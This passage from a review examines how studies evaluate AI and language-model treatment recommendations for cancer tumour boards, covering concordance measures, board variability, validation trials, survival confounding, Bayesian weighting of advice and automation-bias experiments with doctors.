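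Before discussing their marks, the graders gave the board's decision the same mark in only 31% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. They gave GPT-5-Thinking's treatment advice the same mark in 77% of cases, yet kappa was still below 0.2. Nearly all the marks for that advice were high, so the graders would often have agreed by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. A low kappa can therefore mean that graders disagree or that their marks hardly vary, and readers also need the percentage agreement to tell which.

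A model can also earn high average grades while giving some dangerous answers. One model recommended the immunotherapy drug nivolumab for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot without discussing the risk to the blood vessels.

### Why the board is an imperfect reference

Treating the board's decisions as correct would be reasonable if any competent board would have made the same ones. Tini and colleagues tested something close to this by asking a radiation oncologist from outside the board to decide on the same patients. The oncologist agreed with the board in 90% of cases (κ = 0.72), which makes 90% a more realistic target than 100%. ChatGPT-4's agreement with the board was 14 percentage points lower than the oncologist's.

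The oncologist had the same written summaries as ChatGPT-4, so missing information does not explain the 14-point gap. It may explain some of the oncologist's disagreements with the board, because the board could also use what its members knew about the patient.

Boards also disagree with their own earlier decisions. Somashekhar and colleagues, in a study described by Dogan and colleagues, compared Watson for Oncology's advice in 2016 with the decisions a breast cancer board had made between 2014 and 2016. Agreement was 73%. The board then reconsidered the mismatched cases without seeing Watson's answers, and agreement rose to 93%. Treatment had changed in the meantime, so some of the original mismatches probably arose because the board's decisions were out of date. However, agreement could not fall, because the board reviewed only the mismatched cases. It might also have changed some of the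 matching decisions if it had reviewed them.

A model can be judged against guidelines instead of a board's decisions, but the two standards can give opposite results. In the neuro-oncology study, ChatGPT-4 recommended radiotherapy too rarely by the standard of European guidelines and too often by the board's. The guidelines clearly covered 61 of the 101 patients, and all 14 of the model's errors in that group were failures to recommend radiotherapy. When its recommendations for all 101 patients were compared with the board's, three-quarters of the mismatches were cases where it recommended radiotherapy and the board did not. The results differed because the board often withheld radiotherapy when the guidelines advised it.

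Some of the board's departures from the guidelines were probably right for the patient. One patient was a frail 80-year-old with a meningioma (a usually slow-growing tumour) that doctors had found by accident. The board chose observation, while ChatGPT-4 recommended radiotherapy. In another case, ChatGPT-4 failed to recommend radiotherapy after surgery for a newly diagnosed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, although the guideline clearly recommended it. Each case counts as one error, but leaving out radiotherapy in the second could have shortened the patient's life.

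Krollmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking and the board each followed the German guideline fully in 21 of 30 cases. The two were not interchangeable despite their equal scores. Both followed the guideline fully in 17 cases, only the model did in 4, only the board did in 4, and neither did in 5. One surgeon decided what the guideline recommended for each patient, which made the standard less objective.

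The model's advice also varied between runs. The researchers ran every case three times under each of three sets of guidelines, and the advice matched fully across all three runs in only 68% of the combinations of case and guidelines. When Tini and colleagues repeated their questions after 30 days, ChatGPT-4 gave the same yes or no in 100 of 101 cases. The two studies used different models and patients, but a yes-or-no answer also has much less room to vary than a full treatment plan.

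Boards may also have good reasons to disagree with the model. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which teams rejected guideline-consistent advice because of the patient's other illnesses, previous side effects or preferences, none of which were in the model's input. The board and the model would disagree in this way about the 72-year-old man who looks after his wife if a specialist nurse mentioned her at the meeting.

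Agreement can also be misleading, because the board and the software can make the same mistake. If the board had missed the kidney result on the scanned page too, both would have recommended cisplatin for the woman with laryngeal cancer. A concordance study would have counted that as a success.

### BEACON's two boards for each case

A French study called BEACON is trying to measure how much boards disagree and use the result to judge the models. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists the Paris public hospital group as the study's sponsor. The researchers have written 100 invented cases, 20 each for breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynaecological cancers. Every case goes to two independent boards and six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1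 Pro. The boards first see each case in the meeting, so they can't prepare an answer in advance.

Software divides each recommendation into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drug treatment, and further tests. For each part, a pair of recommendations scores 2 if they select the same options, 1 if they share only some, and 0 if they share none. The researchers will use this score to compare each model with each board, and the two boards with each other.

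Suppose a model's average agreement score with the boards is 1.4. That is almost as close as another board would come if the boards average 1.5 with each other, but it is a poor result if they average 1.9. An ordinary concordance study can't distinguish these cases because it includes only one board.

When the two boards select different options, the researchers label that part of the case "equipoise", meaning there may be no single right answer, and analyse it separately. An independent panel then reviews these cases and all other mismatches without knowing whether a recommendation came from a board or a model. The researchers also count recommendations that could cause serious harm, which agreement scores can hide. They run each model five times on every case at the same setting, so the results should show how much its recommendations vary.

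The design still has limits. The listed hospitals are all in or near Paris, and their boards may share habits that boards elsewhere do not. Using invented patients puts models and boards on an equal footing, but the boards lose what a nurse or surgeon would have learned from meeting the patient. The models have no tools, web access or retrieved guidelines, so the results will not apply directly to a grounded system like HemaGuide. The scoring may also favour long answers somewhat, because a model that lists several options is more likely to match the board on one of them. The study is due to finish in March 2027.

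### Agreement and survival in the Korean liver study

Two boards that agree can both be wrong, so one can also check agreement against what happened to the patients. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, using a national registry of 13,614 Koreans diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 they asked three models to choose one treatment for each patient and compared each choice with the treatment the patient had received. Gemini 2.0 chose the treatment the patient had received in 32.7% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 31.1% and Claude 3.5 in 26.8%.

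These figures are much lower than those in the tumour board studies, but they measure agreement with the treatment patients received, which may differ from what a board recommended, perhaps because the patient declined it or became too ill. The registry also lacked details of the scans, such as exactly where in the liver the tumour was. The method may have lowered the scores further. The researchers gave the models a spreadsheet of patients and asked them to add a column of treatments, which a model might do by applying a few crude rules to the whole file. By contrast, *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* reported "substantial concordance" when it compared models with the recommendations of one hospital's board.

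Among patients with early cancer, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's choice died at a rate 26% lower than the others, after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the groups. Among patients with advanced cancer, the death rate was 65% higher for those whose treatment matched. The other two models showed the same pattern, and for intermediate cancer there was little or no link between matching and survival. If matching caused these differences, doctors would do better to follow ChatGPT for early cancers and avoid its advice for advanced ones.

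A more plausible explanation is confounding by indication, since doctors chose treatments partly according to how ill the patients were. For early cancer, the most common mismatch was that ChatGPT 4o recommended surgery but doctors used a less demanding treatment. They used chemoembolisation, which delivers chemotherapy to the tumour and blocks its blood supply, in 843 cases and destroyed the tumour with heat in 839. Early-stage patients whose treatment did not match the model's recommendation were older on average and had blood tests indicating weaker livers, so many would probably have died sooner whatever the model had recommended.

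In advanced cancer the difference reversed. ChatGPT 4o usually followed the guidelines and recommended drugs or supportive care. Doctors often chose more active treatment for patients who seemed strong enough, and these patients were counted as mismatched. The matched patients had worse prospects from the start, because 62% of them had cancer that had spread beyond the liver, compared with 24% of the mismatched patients.

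Yang and colleagues tried to remove these differences by giving some patients more weight in the analysis, so that the matched and mismatched groups had similar recorded characteristics. The pattern persisted, but weighting can't balance what the registry did not record, including what the patient wanted and the position of the tumour, which may determine whether a surgeon can operate. The researchers attribute the pattern to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the models' advice.

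Another analysis supports the same conclusion. For several treatments, including heat treatment of early cancers, patients who received the treatment in line with ChatGPT 4o's advice did not outlive the average patient who received it. They should have lived longer if the model were good at identifying who should have that treatment.

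## Whether the systems improve decisions

A system that always agrees with the tumour board adds nothing, but one that often disagrees might help if it catches something the board missed. To find out which systems help, researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the list, and then look at patients' outcomes. The table lists the main tests from weakest evidence to strongest.

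| Test | What the researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Run the finished system on past cases from a hospital that did not help to build it | Whether its agreement with experts holds up elsewhere |
| Silent trial | Run it on current cases, with the output hidden from everyone treating the patient | Whether it copes with live, unselected records |
| Comparison with and without the system | Have clinicians decide test cases both ways | Whether the list changes their answers |
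| Live use with recorded changes | Show the list to a working team and note what it changes | Whether the list alters real decisions, and how |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Assign the system to some teams at random and follow the patients | Whether patients do better |

### HemaGuide at a second hospital and in a silent trial

The developers of HemaGuide, the system for blood cancers, have completed the first two tests. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the system agreed with the tumour board in 81.8% of 555 cases from a second academic centre. This suggests that it learned more than the practices of the hospital that built it. The cases covered 47 diseases, an average of about 12 cases each, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how the system performs on the rare ones.

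In the silent trial, HemaGuide processed 64 consecutive, unselected cases over one month and agreed with the board in 53 of them (82.8%). Agreement was almost the same as in the external validation, although with only 64 cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 72% to 90%. The full workflow took a median of 39 seconds on ordinary hardware, not counting the time a doctor would need to check the result. Because nobody treating the patients saw the output, the trial could not show whether it would have improved any of the 11 decisions on which HemaGuide and the board differed.

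The Hyderabad study of GPT-4 or GPT-5 also ran alongside a working board, and agreement was lowest on the choice of drugs. According to ESMO Daily Reporter, the average score was 1.74 out of 2 for the aim of treatment, 1.68 for radiotherapy, 1.55 for surgery and 1.40 for the choice of drugs. A team is more likely to want a ranked list for choosing between drugs than for deciding whether to attempt a cure, so the overall score may make such a system look better than it is.

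### What no errors in 64 cases means

Reviewers found hallucinations in 2 of the 664 HemaGuide cases they evaluated (0.3%), which included 45 from an earlier benchmark. Both occurred in the external validation. The silent trial had none, but it was short, so this is weak evidence that hallucinations are rare.

Suppose a system hallucinates in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent cases contain no hallucination is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

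(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the shortcut is called the rule of three. For 64 cases the limit is 3 ÷ 64, or about 4.7%, so the silent trial is compatible with a system that hallucinates for roughly one patient in 21. The limit for the larger set, which had 2 hallucinations in 664 cases, is just under 1%. A hospital would need 3,000 consecutive cases without a hallucination to get a limit of 0.1%.

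The same caution applies to HemaGuide's classification of genetic variants. It classified 70 and never labelled a cancer-driving one as harmless. The upper limit on the rate of this error would be 4.3% if all 70 were cancer-driving, and higher if only some were.

A hallucination count also misses omissions, which may explain some of the 112 external and silent cases in which HemaGuide disagreed with the board.

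### Doctors with and without the ranked list

HemaGuide's developers also ran a small simulation with resident physicians (doctors still training in a specialty). With HemaGuide's help, the residents agreed with the reference decisions almost as often as senior physicians did, and in some comparisons more often than seniors assessing cases in their own field. This is encouraging for hospitals without a specialist in every blood cancer. However, a resident who copied every answer from HemaGuide would probably have scored about as well as HemaGuide itself, so a high score does not prove that the residents' own judgement improved.

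Cui and colleagues tested their liver cancer model, HCC-STAR, in more detail. Three residents and four attendings (specialists with five to ten years' experience) ranked treatments for 60 past cases, first on their own. At least two weeks later, they ranked treatments for the same cases with the model's ranked options and reasons on screen, and could accept, reorder or reject the options. A panel of three senior specialists had set the correct rankings.

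| | Residents alone | Residents with list | Attendings alone | Attendings with list | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first choice | 63.3% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy over first two choices | 72.5% | 86.8% | 80.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy over first three choices | 72.5% | 97.1% | 83.3% | 91.2% | 98.3% |
| Average time per case | 26.3 s | 23.5 s | 59.2 s | 27.4 s | not given |

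According to the paper's abstract, the model helps both groups make more accurate decisions faster. But the attendings' first choices became slightly less accurate. With only four attendings, the fall could easily be due to chance. Both groups improved most in their second and third choices. The list may have reminded them of options they had overlooked, or they may have copied the lower part of it.

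The order of the sessions is a problem because everyone worked alone first and with the model second. By the second session, a doctor might have remembered a difficult case, looked something up or become quicker at the task. Any of these could have improved the results without help from the model and may explain part of the 32 seconds per case that the attendings saved. A two-week gap makes the cases harder to remember but does not remove the other effects.

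The correct answers also followed guidelines, as did the expert scores that Cui and colleagues used to train the model. Doctors whose choices moved towards the model's ranking therefore tended to move towards the correct answers. For the 44-year-old man with one small tumour, one attending changed the first choice from ablation to surgery. The study counted this as a correction, although the two options were close.

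An older experiment at breast clinics handled the order of cases better. *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* describes how 24 clinicians worked through invented cases, with the software's advice for some and without it for others. The researchers used a balanced crossover, which spreads practice effects evenly between the two conditions. But the software matched the expert panel's recommendations in all 15 test cases, so the researchers could not learn what would happen when the advice was bad.

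Watson for Oncology changed non-specialists' treatment choices much more than specialists'. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, oncologists who did not routinely treat breast cancer changed their preferred treatment in about 39% of cases, compared with 6.4% for breast cancer specialists. The non-specialists chose a treatment that Watson classed as recommended or worth considering in 75.5% of cases without its help and 95.3% with it, while the specialists went from 89.7% to 88.5%. The study used Watson's own categories to define a good choice, so the non-specialists' apparent improvement shows mainly that they followed Watson. Because they changed their choices more often, any bad advice would also have affected them more.

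### When 75% of changed decisions were better

Bouaud (2020) describes a system, part of a European project called DESIREE, that applied several hundred if-then rules from each of three breast cancer guidelines. In July 2019, specialists in Spain and France used it to reconsider past patients in 17 simulated tumour boards. The researchers compared the new decisions with the original ones and used outside judgement to assess those that had changed.

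The specialists changed 24 of 138 decisions (17.4%). An external breast cancer expert judged the new decision strictly better in 18 of the 24 (75%), or 13% of all decisions. Lukac and colleagues repeat the 75% in their review without giving the number of decisions it is based on, which makes the effect look larger than it was.

Even the 13% is hard to interpret. In one example of an improvement, the original decision was "endocrine therapy" and the new one was "tamoxifen therapy". Tamoxifen is a type of endocrine therapy, so the board may have meant it all along. A more precise record is useful, but it doesn't necessarily change the patient's treatment. Boards also change their minds when they reconsider old cases without a computer, as one did in the Watson study where it reviewed its mismatched decisions. DESIREE needed a comparison group of cases that specialists reconsidered without the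 system.

The system also had little room to improve decisions, because 99.3% of the original decisions already complied with its guidelines. With the system, 97.1% complied. Bouaud attributes most of the exceptions to the interface, which sometimes showed so many recommendations that clinicians could not find the one they wanted. The clinicians thought the system would be more useful in hospitals without breast cancer experts, and wanted it to cover more complex patients.

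*Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions*, a news item from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), reports that two studies found fewer errors and higher agreement between professionals with AI support. Fewer errors would be good evidence of benefit if the people counting them didn't know which decisions had AI support. Higher agreement is much weaker evidence, since doctors who follow the same AI ranking will agree more often even when the ranking is wrong.

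### A live test with 17 patients in Mainz

The head and neck study in which a model's output pointed to a missing examination was a live test at the regular tumour board of the University Medical Center in Mainz, Germany. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports that the two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, ran on an ordinary laptop, which kept patient data inside the hospital. The prompt instructed the models to follow German guidelines first but did not include the guidelines' text.

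The ethics committee required the board to decide on each of the 17 patients before seeing the models' output, so that the output would not influence the decision. It allowed the board to change its recommendation afterwards only if a model's output revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

The missing examination led to the only change, which affected 1 of 17 recommendations (6%). It concerned an incidental finding on a staging scan, which gemma's output had mentioned. Board members were more optimistic in their questionnaires, indicating in 30% of their ratings of gemma and 23% of their ratings of gpt-oss that the output could improve the board's decision. Some of the gap may be due to the committee's rule, which excluded changes that were merely worth considering.

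| | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the board on cure or palliative care | 16 of 17 (94%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Named the board's full first-line treatment anywhere | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Put that treatment first | 6 of 17 (35%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Median rating of medical adequacy, out of 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ratings that flagged a potential hazard | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |
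| Median length of answer | 256 words | 105 words |

Gemma named the board's treatment for ten patients but put it first for only six, so a reader who looked only at the top option would have missed it for the other four. For seven patients, gpt-oss recommended more tests instead of a clear treatment. It often recommended a PET-CT, a scan that can show cancer throughout the body, and in five cases made the scan a condition for any further recommendation. The board requested this scan for only one patient.

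The hazard percentages refer to ratings, not patients. Several board members rated each answer, so one bad answer could be rated hazardous several times. Their comments describe some serious mistakes. The models sometimes mistook a biopsy for an operation to remove the tumour, and sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents. They also recommended further treatment after surgery for some patients without risk factors and omitted it for others who had them.

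Preparing each case, including running both models, took about 15 minutes, although a doctor already checks every submission before the meeting. Discussing the output added a few minutes per patient, which could be as long as the entire discussion of a patient in a British urology meeting.

### Why 17 patients cannot settle the benefit

The 95% confidence interval for the share of improved recommendations runs from almost 0% to 29%, so the models may not be worth using, or they may improve more than a quarter of recommendations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 17, a second study of the same size would have about a 36% chance of finding no improved recommendations, since (16/17)¹⁷ is about 0.36.

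The study also could not measure the harm the models might do in ordinary use. The board had already made its decisions, which protected patients from automation bias but meant that nobody saw how the board would behave if it saw the list first. The interval for the hazard ratings is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated several ratings of the same answer as independent.

The researchers estimated that future studies would need 240 patients to detect a difference in ratings of improvement and 150 to detect a difference in ratings of hazard. These estimates seem to apply to comparisons between the two models, because the researchers based them on the statistical test they had used to compare the models. Showing that either model benefits patients would require many more patients.

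The Mainz result does support using a program to check for unfinished examinations before the meeting. The one improvement came from noticing an unfinished examination, which a program could do without ranking treatments.

### Changes in routine care

Lukac and colleagues describe a larger observational study, by Xu and colleagues, of routine decision support in hospitals. Clinicians using a Watson-based system changed 105 of 1,977 breast cancer treatment decisions (5%), and adherence to NCCN guidelines rose slightly. The low rate of change suggests that the system made little difference for most patients, but it does not show whether the 105 changes were improvements.

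At Tenon hospital in Paris, specialists used a rule-based system called OncoDoc2 in their regular breast cancer meetings. According to *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management*, the share of decisions that followed the local guideline rose from 79% to 93% after its introduction. Most of the earlier failures were steps missing from the treatment plan, and these became much less common. That fits the Mainz finding that software can help by catching omissions. However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes at the hospital, such as new staff or greater attention to the guideline because of the study.

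The largest live test comes from outside cancer care. Cancerworld, a trade magazine, reports an evaluation covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda Health and OpenAI had built an AI assistant into the patient record. The assistant showed a green, yellow or red signal when clinicians reached certain decisions, and those who used it made 13% fewer treatment errors than a control group. This is a relative reduction, so if errors had occurred in 20 of every 100 visits without the assistant, it would have prevented between two and three of them. A computer prompt can therefore reduce errors in a busy clinic, but this result is weak evidence of how a ranked list would affect a tumour board, where several specialists already check one another's advice.

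### Following the patients

None of these results shows whether cancer patients live longer or feel better when their clinicians see a ranked list. HemaGuide's developers are preparing a clinical trial to test whether the system improves care and long-term outcomes, according to DKFZ.

A British trial of decision support without AI offers a useful model. It tested a package for women over 70 with early breast cancer: an online tool for predicting survival, a short decision aid and a booklet. *Process evaluation of the Bridging the Age Gap in Breast Cancer* reports that half of the trial's 46 sites, chosen at random, used the package while the rest continued with usual care. The main outcome was the patients' quality of life. The protocol, *Bridging the age gap in breast cancer*, also included measures of regret about the decision, changes in treatment, side effects and survival.

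A trial of ranked lists should also randomise whole teams. If the same board saw lists for some patients and not others, its members would soon apply what they had learned from the lists to everyone, which would hide part of the effect. The cost is that patients of one team tend to have similar results, because they share surgeons, equipment and local habits. With m patients per team and a correlation ρ between patients of the same team, the trial is worth only as much as an individually randomised one with this many patients:

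effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 40 teams each enrol 50 patients and ρ is 0.02, the 2,000 patients are worth about 1,010.

Studies should compare meetings that use the ranking with usual meetings, and ideally also with meetings where teams get a simple checklist of missing results and unfinished tests. If the checklist helps just as much, the ranking adds nothing. All teams should have the same time to prepare, since extra preparation alone might improve decisions.

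In every group, the team should record a provisional decision, review the case again with its assigned support, and then record a final decision. The control teams' second review would show how often decisions change without a list. Independent specialists should then judge each changed decision without knowing which version came first or which group the team belonged to. They need the full record and the option to mark a change as worse or as making no real difference. They should also review a sample of unchanged decisions, because a list that omits the best drug may leave a poor decision unchanged.

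Researchers should count harms including unsuitable treatments that patients actually receive, serious side effects, and delays caused by unnecessary scans. They should also time the work of preparing and checking the list as well as the meeting, because a system that shortens the meeting by two minutes could add fifteen minutes to a doctor's preparation.

Survival should be among the outcomes, but few trials could be large enough to detect an effect on it. If the list changes 5% of decisions, as in the Watson study of 1,977 patients, and each change raises the chance of surviving five years by a generous 10 percentage points, survival across all patients rises by half a point. Detecting a rise from 65% to 65.5% with the usual 80% power would take about 285,000 patients, before allowing for similarities among patients treated by the same team. If researchers enrolled only complicated patients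 and the list changed 20% of their decisions, about 17,600 would be enough. The blinded judgements and quality of life are therefore more realistic main outcomes, with survival as a check for serious harm.

Several reporting standards apply to this research. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of trials that test AI, and CONSORT-AI covers the reports of randomised trials. A trial that randomises teams should also follow the CONSORT extension for cluster trials. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in live care, such as the one in Mainz, which should report how clinicians used the system as well as how accurate it was. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate large language models, including tests on past cases. CONSORT-AI requires researchers to state which version of the system they tested and how they dealt with missing or poor-quality input. Readers need those details to judge whether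 a trial's findings still apply after the supplier changes the model, or to a patient whose kidney test result is on a scanned page.

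## How clinicians should weigh a suggestion

No trial has yet shown that ranked lists help cancer patients, so a team that receives one must decide for itself how much to trust it. A standard rule for combining an opinion with new advice is to start from how confident the team was before seeing the advice, then adjust according to how reliable the adviser is on similar cases.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

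Suppose only two treatments are possible, X and Y, and one of them is better for the patient. The board is 80% confident in X, which means odds of 4 to 1. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time then recommends Y. Bayes' rule gives the board's new odds:

new odds on X = prior odds on X × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the adviser would recommend Y if X were better, divided by the chance of the same recommendation if Y were better. Here it is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or one quarter. The new odds are 4 × ¼, or 1 to 1, so the board's confidence in X falls to 50% because the two opposing opinions are equally reliable.

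If the adviser is right only 65% of the time on such cases, the ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54. The new odds are about 2.15 to 1, and confidence in X falls to about 68%. The board should still prefer X, but it has reason to look at the scan again.

A team can rarely put exact numbers into this formula. HemaGuide's 82%, for example, measures agreement with a board, not correctness, and averages over many kinds of case. The board's own 80% confidence is useful only if the board is right in about 80% of the cases where it feels that sure. Even so, the formula shows roughly how far a disagreement should shift a team's view, which is usually part of the way.

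The formula applies to questions of fact. A disagreement about how to weigh survival against speech is for the patient to settle.

### Shared sources and missing facts

The calculation assumed that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the board's, which is unlikely if both rely on the same guideline and the same record. An independent adviser who is right 65% of the time would be wrong in 35% of the cases that the board gets wrong. Suppose instead that the shared sources make the adviser wrong in 70% of those cases, while the adviser's overall accuracy stays at 65%.

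| Adviser | Board's confidence in X if the adviser recommends Y | Board's confidence in X if the adviser recommends X |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, independent | 50% | 94% |
| Right 65% of the time, independent | 68% | 88% |
| Right 65% of the time, shares many of the board's errors | 78% | 81% |

In the last row, agreement raises the board's confidence only from 80% to 81%. Asking a second language model adds little for the same reason, since different models tend to fail on the same questions.

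A recommendation can lose its value when the software is missing a relevant fact. The software that overlooked the scanned page would have recommended cisplatin for the woman with laryngeal cancer whether her kidneys were healthy or failing, so its recommendation is no evidence that her kidneys could tolerate the drug (its likelihood ratio on that question is exactly 1). A doctor who has read the page should ignore the recommendation on that point, however accurate the software usually is.

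### Doctors who give AI too little weight

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, compared 372 Danish primary care doctors with this rule. The survey experiment covered both diagnosis and treatment. Doctors read about invented patients with symptoms of a urinary infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then received a positive or negative result and answered again. Some doctors learned that the result came from a urine dipstick, a familiar test, and others that it came from a hypothetical AI tool. (The tool predicted laboratory results from patient data and was not a language model.)

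Both tools had the same stated accuracy, giving a positive result for 80% of patients with an infection and a negative result for 60% of those without one. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio for infection of 0.80 ÷ 0.40, or 2, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or one third. A doctor who initially put the probability of infection at 50% should raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one, whichever tool was used.

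Doctors moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. About a third of the doctors with the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. Doctors who ignored the tool tended to mention general scepticism or the tool's lack of transparency, while those who used it mentioned its accuracy or the extra data behind it. None mentioned legal liability. Doctors' ages, their familiarity with generative AI and the quality of their prescribing did not predict who would use the tool.

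The doctors gave too little weight to negative AI results in particular, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

The doctors also counted the same evidence twice. In a later part of the experiment, they saw both results, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result. The dipstick gave those doctors no new information, yet they changed their estimates almost as much as doctors who believed the two results were independent. A tumour board would make the same mistake if it counted the software's list and the guideline as separate evidence for a drug when the software had taken its answer from that guideline.

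### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Other experiments found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people accept an automated suggestion without the scrutiny that would have exposed its error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of diagnosis in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The advice was free of errors for half the doctors, but for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

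Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Consulting the advice was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have this effect, whether or not it came from AI. The trial can't rule that out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The Danish results partly support the objection, since doctors there trusted a result less when it was labelled as AI. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors.

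A mistaken AI suggestion can harm a patient just as much even if the doctor would have believed the same mistake in a textbook. But if doctors are vulnerable to wrong information in general, training them to be suspicious of AI may achieve less than reducing the system's errors or marking its doubtful answers.

An earlier diagnostic experiment suggests that experience protects doctors only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

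A 2026 successor to the Pakistani trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings help doctors use AI advice. In the trial, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Some doctors also saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case. The researchers derived both the light and the rating from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

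That is a useful gain, although the trial doesn't show which part of the warning produced it. Other models may also be better at detecting errors a researcher planted than errors they would have made themselves. If all the models left the same option off a treatment list, the traffic light might stay green.

### Experiments on treatment

Fewer experiments concern treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors used an AI system that supposedly identified which patients would respond to a drug. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, 30 labelled highly sensitive to the drug and 30 less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

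In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked equally well whatever a patient's label, with 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovering. The doctors still treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and only 56% of the others. On average, about 13 of the 30 patients without that label went untreated, and about 7 more of them would have recovered with the drug.

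In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 0 out of 100. Doctors rated it 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest.

The AI's labels also led doctors to collect too little of the evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, a doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. A tumour board that always chooses the first option on a list would likewise rarely see how patients did on the second.

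These experiments were deliberately artificial. The doctors knew nothing about the patients except the label, and they may have assumed that somebody had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. However, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues found a related effect in bladder cancer treatment (*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*). Software outlined the area to irradiate and doctors corrected the outline, but the accuracy of the corrected version still depended strongly on the accuracy of the draft.

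Good advice from an AI can improve doctors' treatment plans. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors wrote management plans for 200 scenarios, then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Most of the original failures were omissions, such as a missing test, first-line treatment or safety check. The plans moved up a grade in 51 scenarios and down in 6. The doctors added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4% of scenarios and dropped a required test in 3.5%.

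The benefit of AI support varies with clinicians' expertise. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found that it raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists, but produced no statistically significant gain among expert specialists. An older study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), found that machine-learning recommendations did not significantly improve 220 clinicians' choices of antidepressant.

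Doctors may be less suggestible in a working clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers looked for traces of a chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, in diagnosis, treatment plans or anything else. It is reassuring that doctors did not seem to copy the chatbot, but it also had no visible effect on their decisions.

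### Whether the team or the AI should judge first

Doctors may be able to guard against automation bias by committing to an answer before they see the AI's. A general practice trainee in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, said of using a model, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

Clinicians who decide before seeing an AI's suggestion can still be misled by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave their own interpretation and then saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

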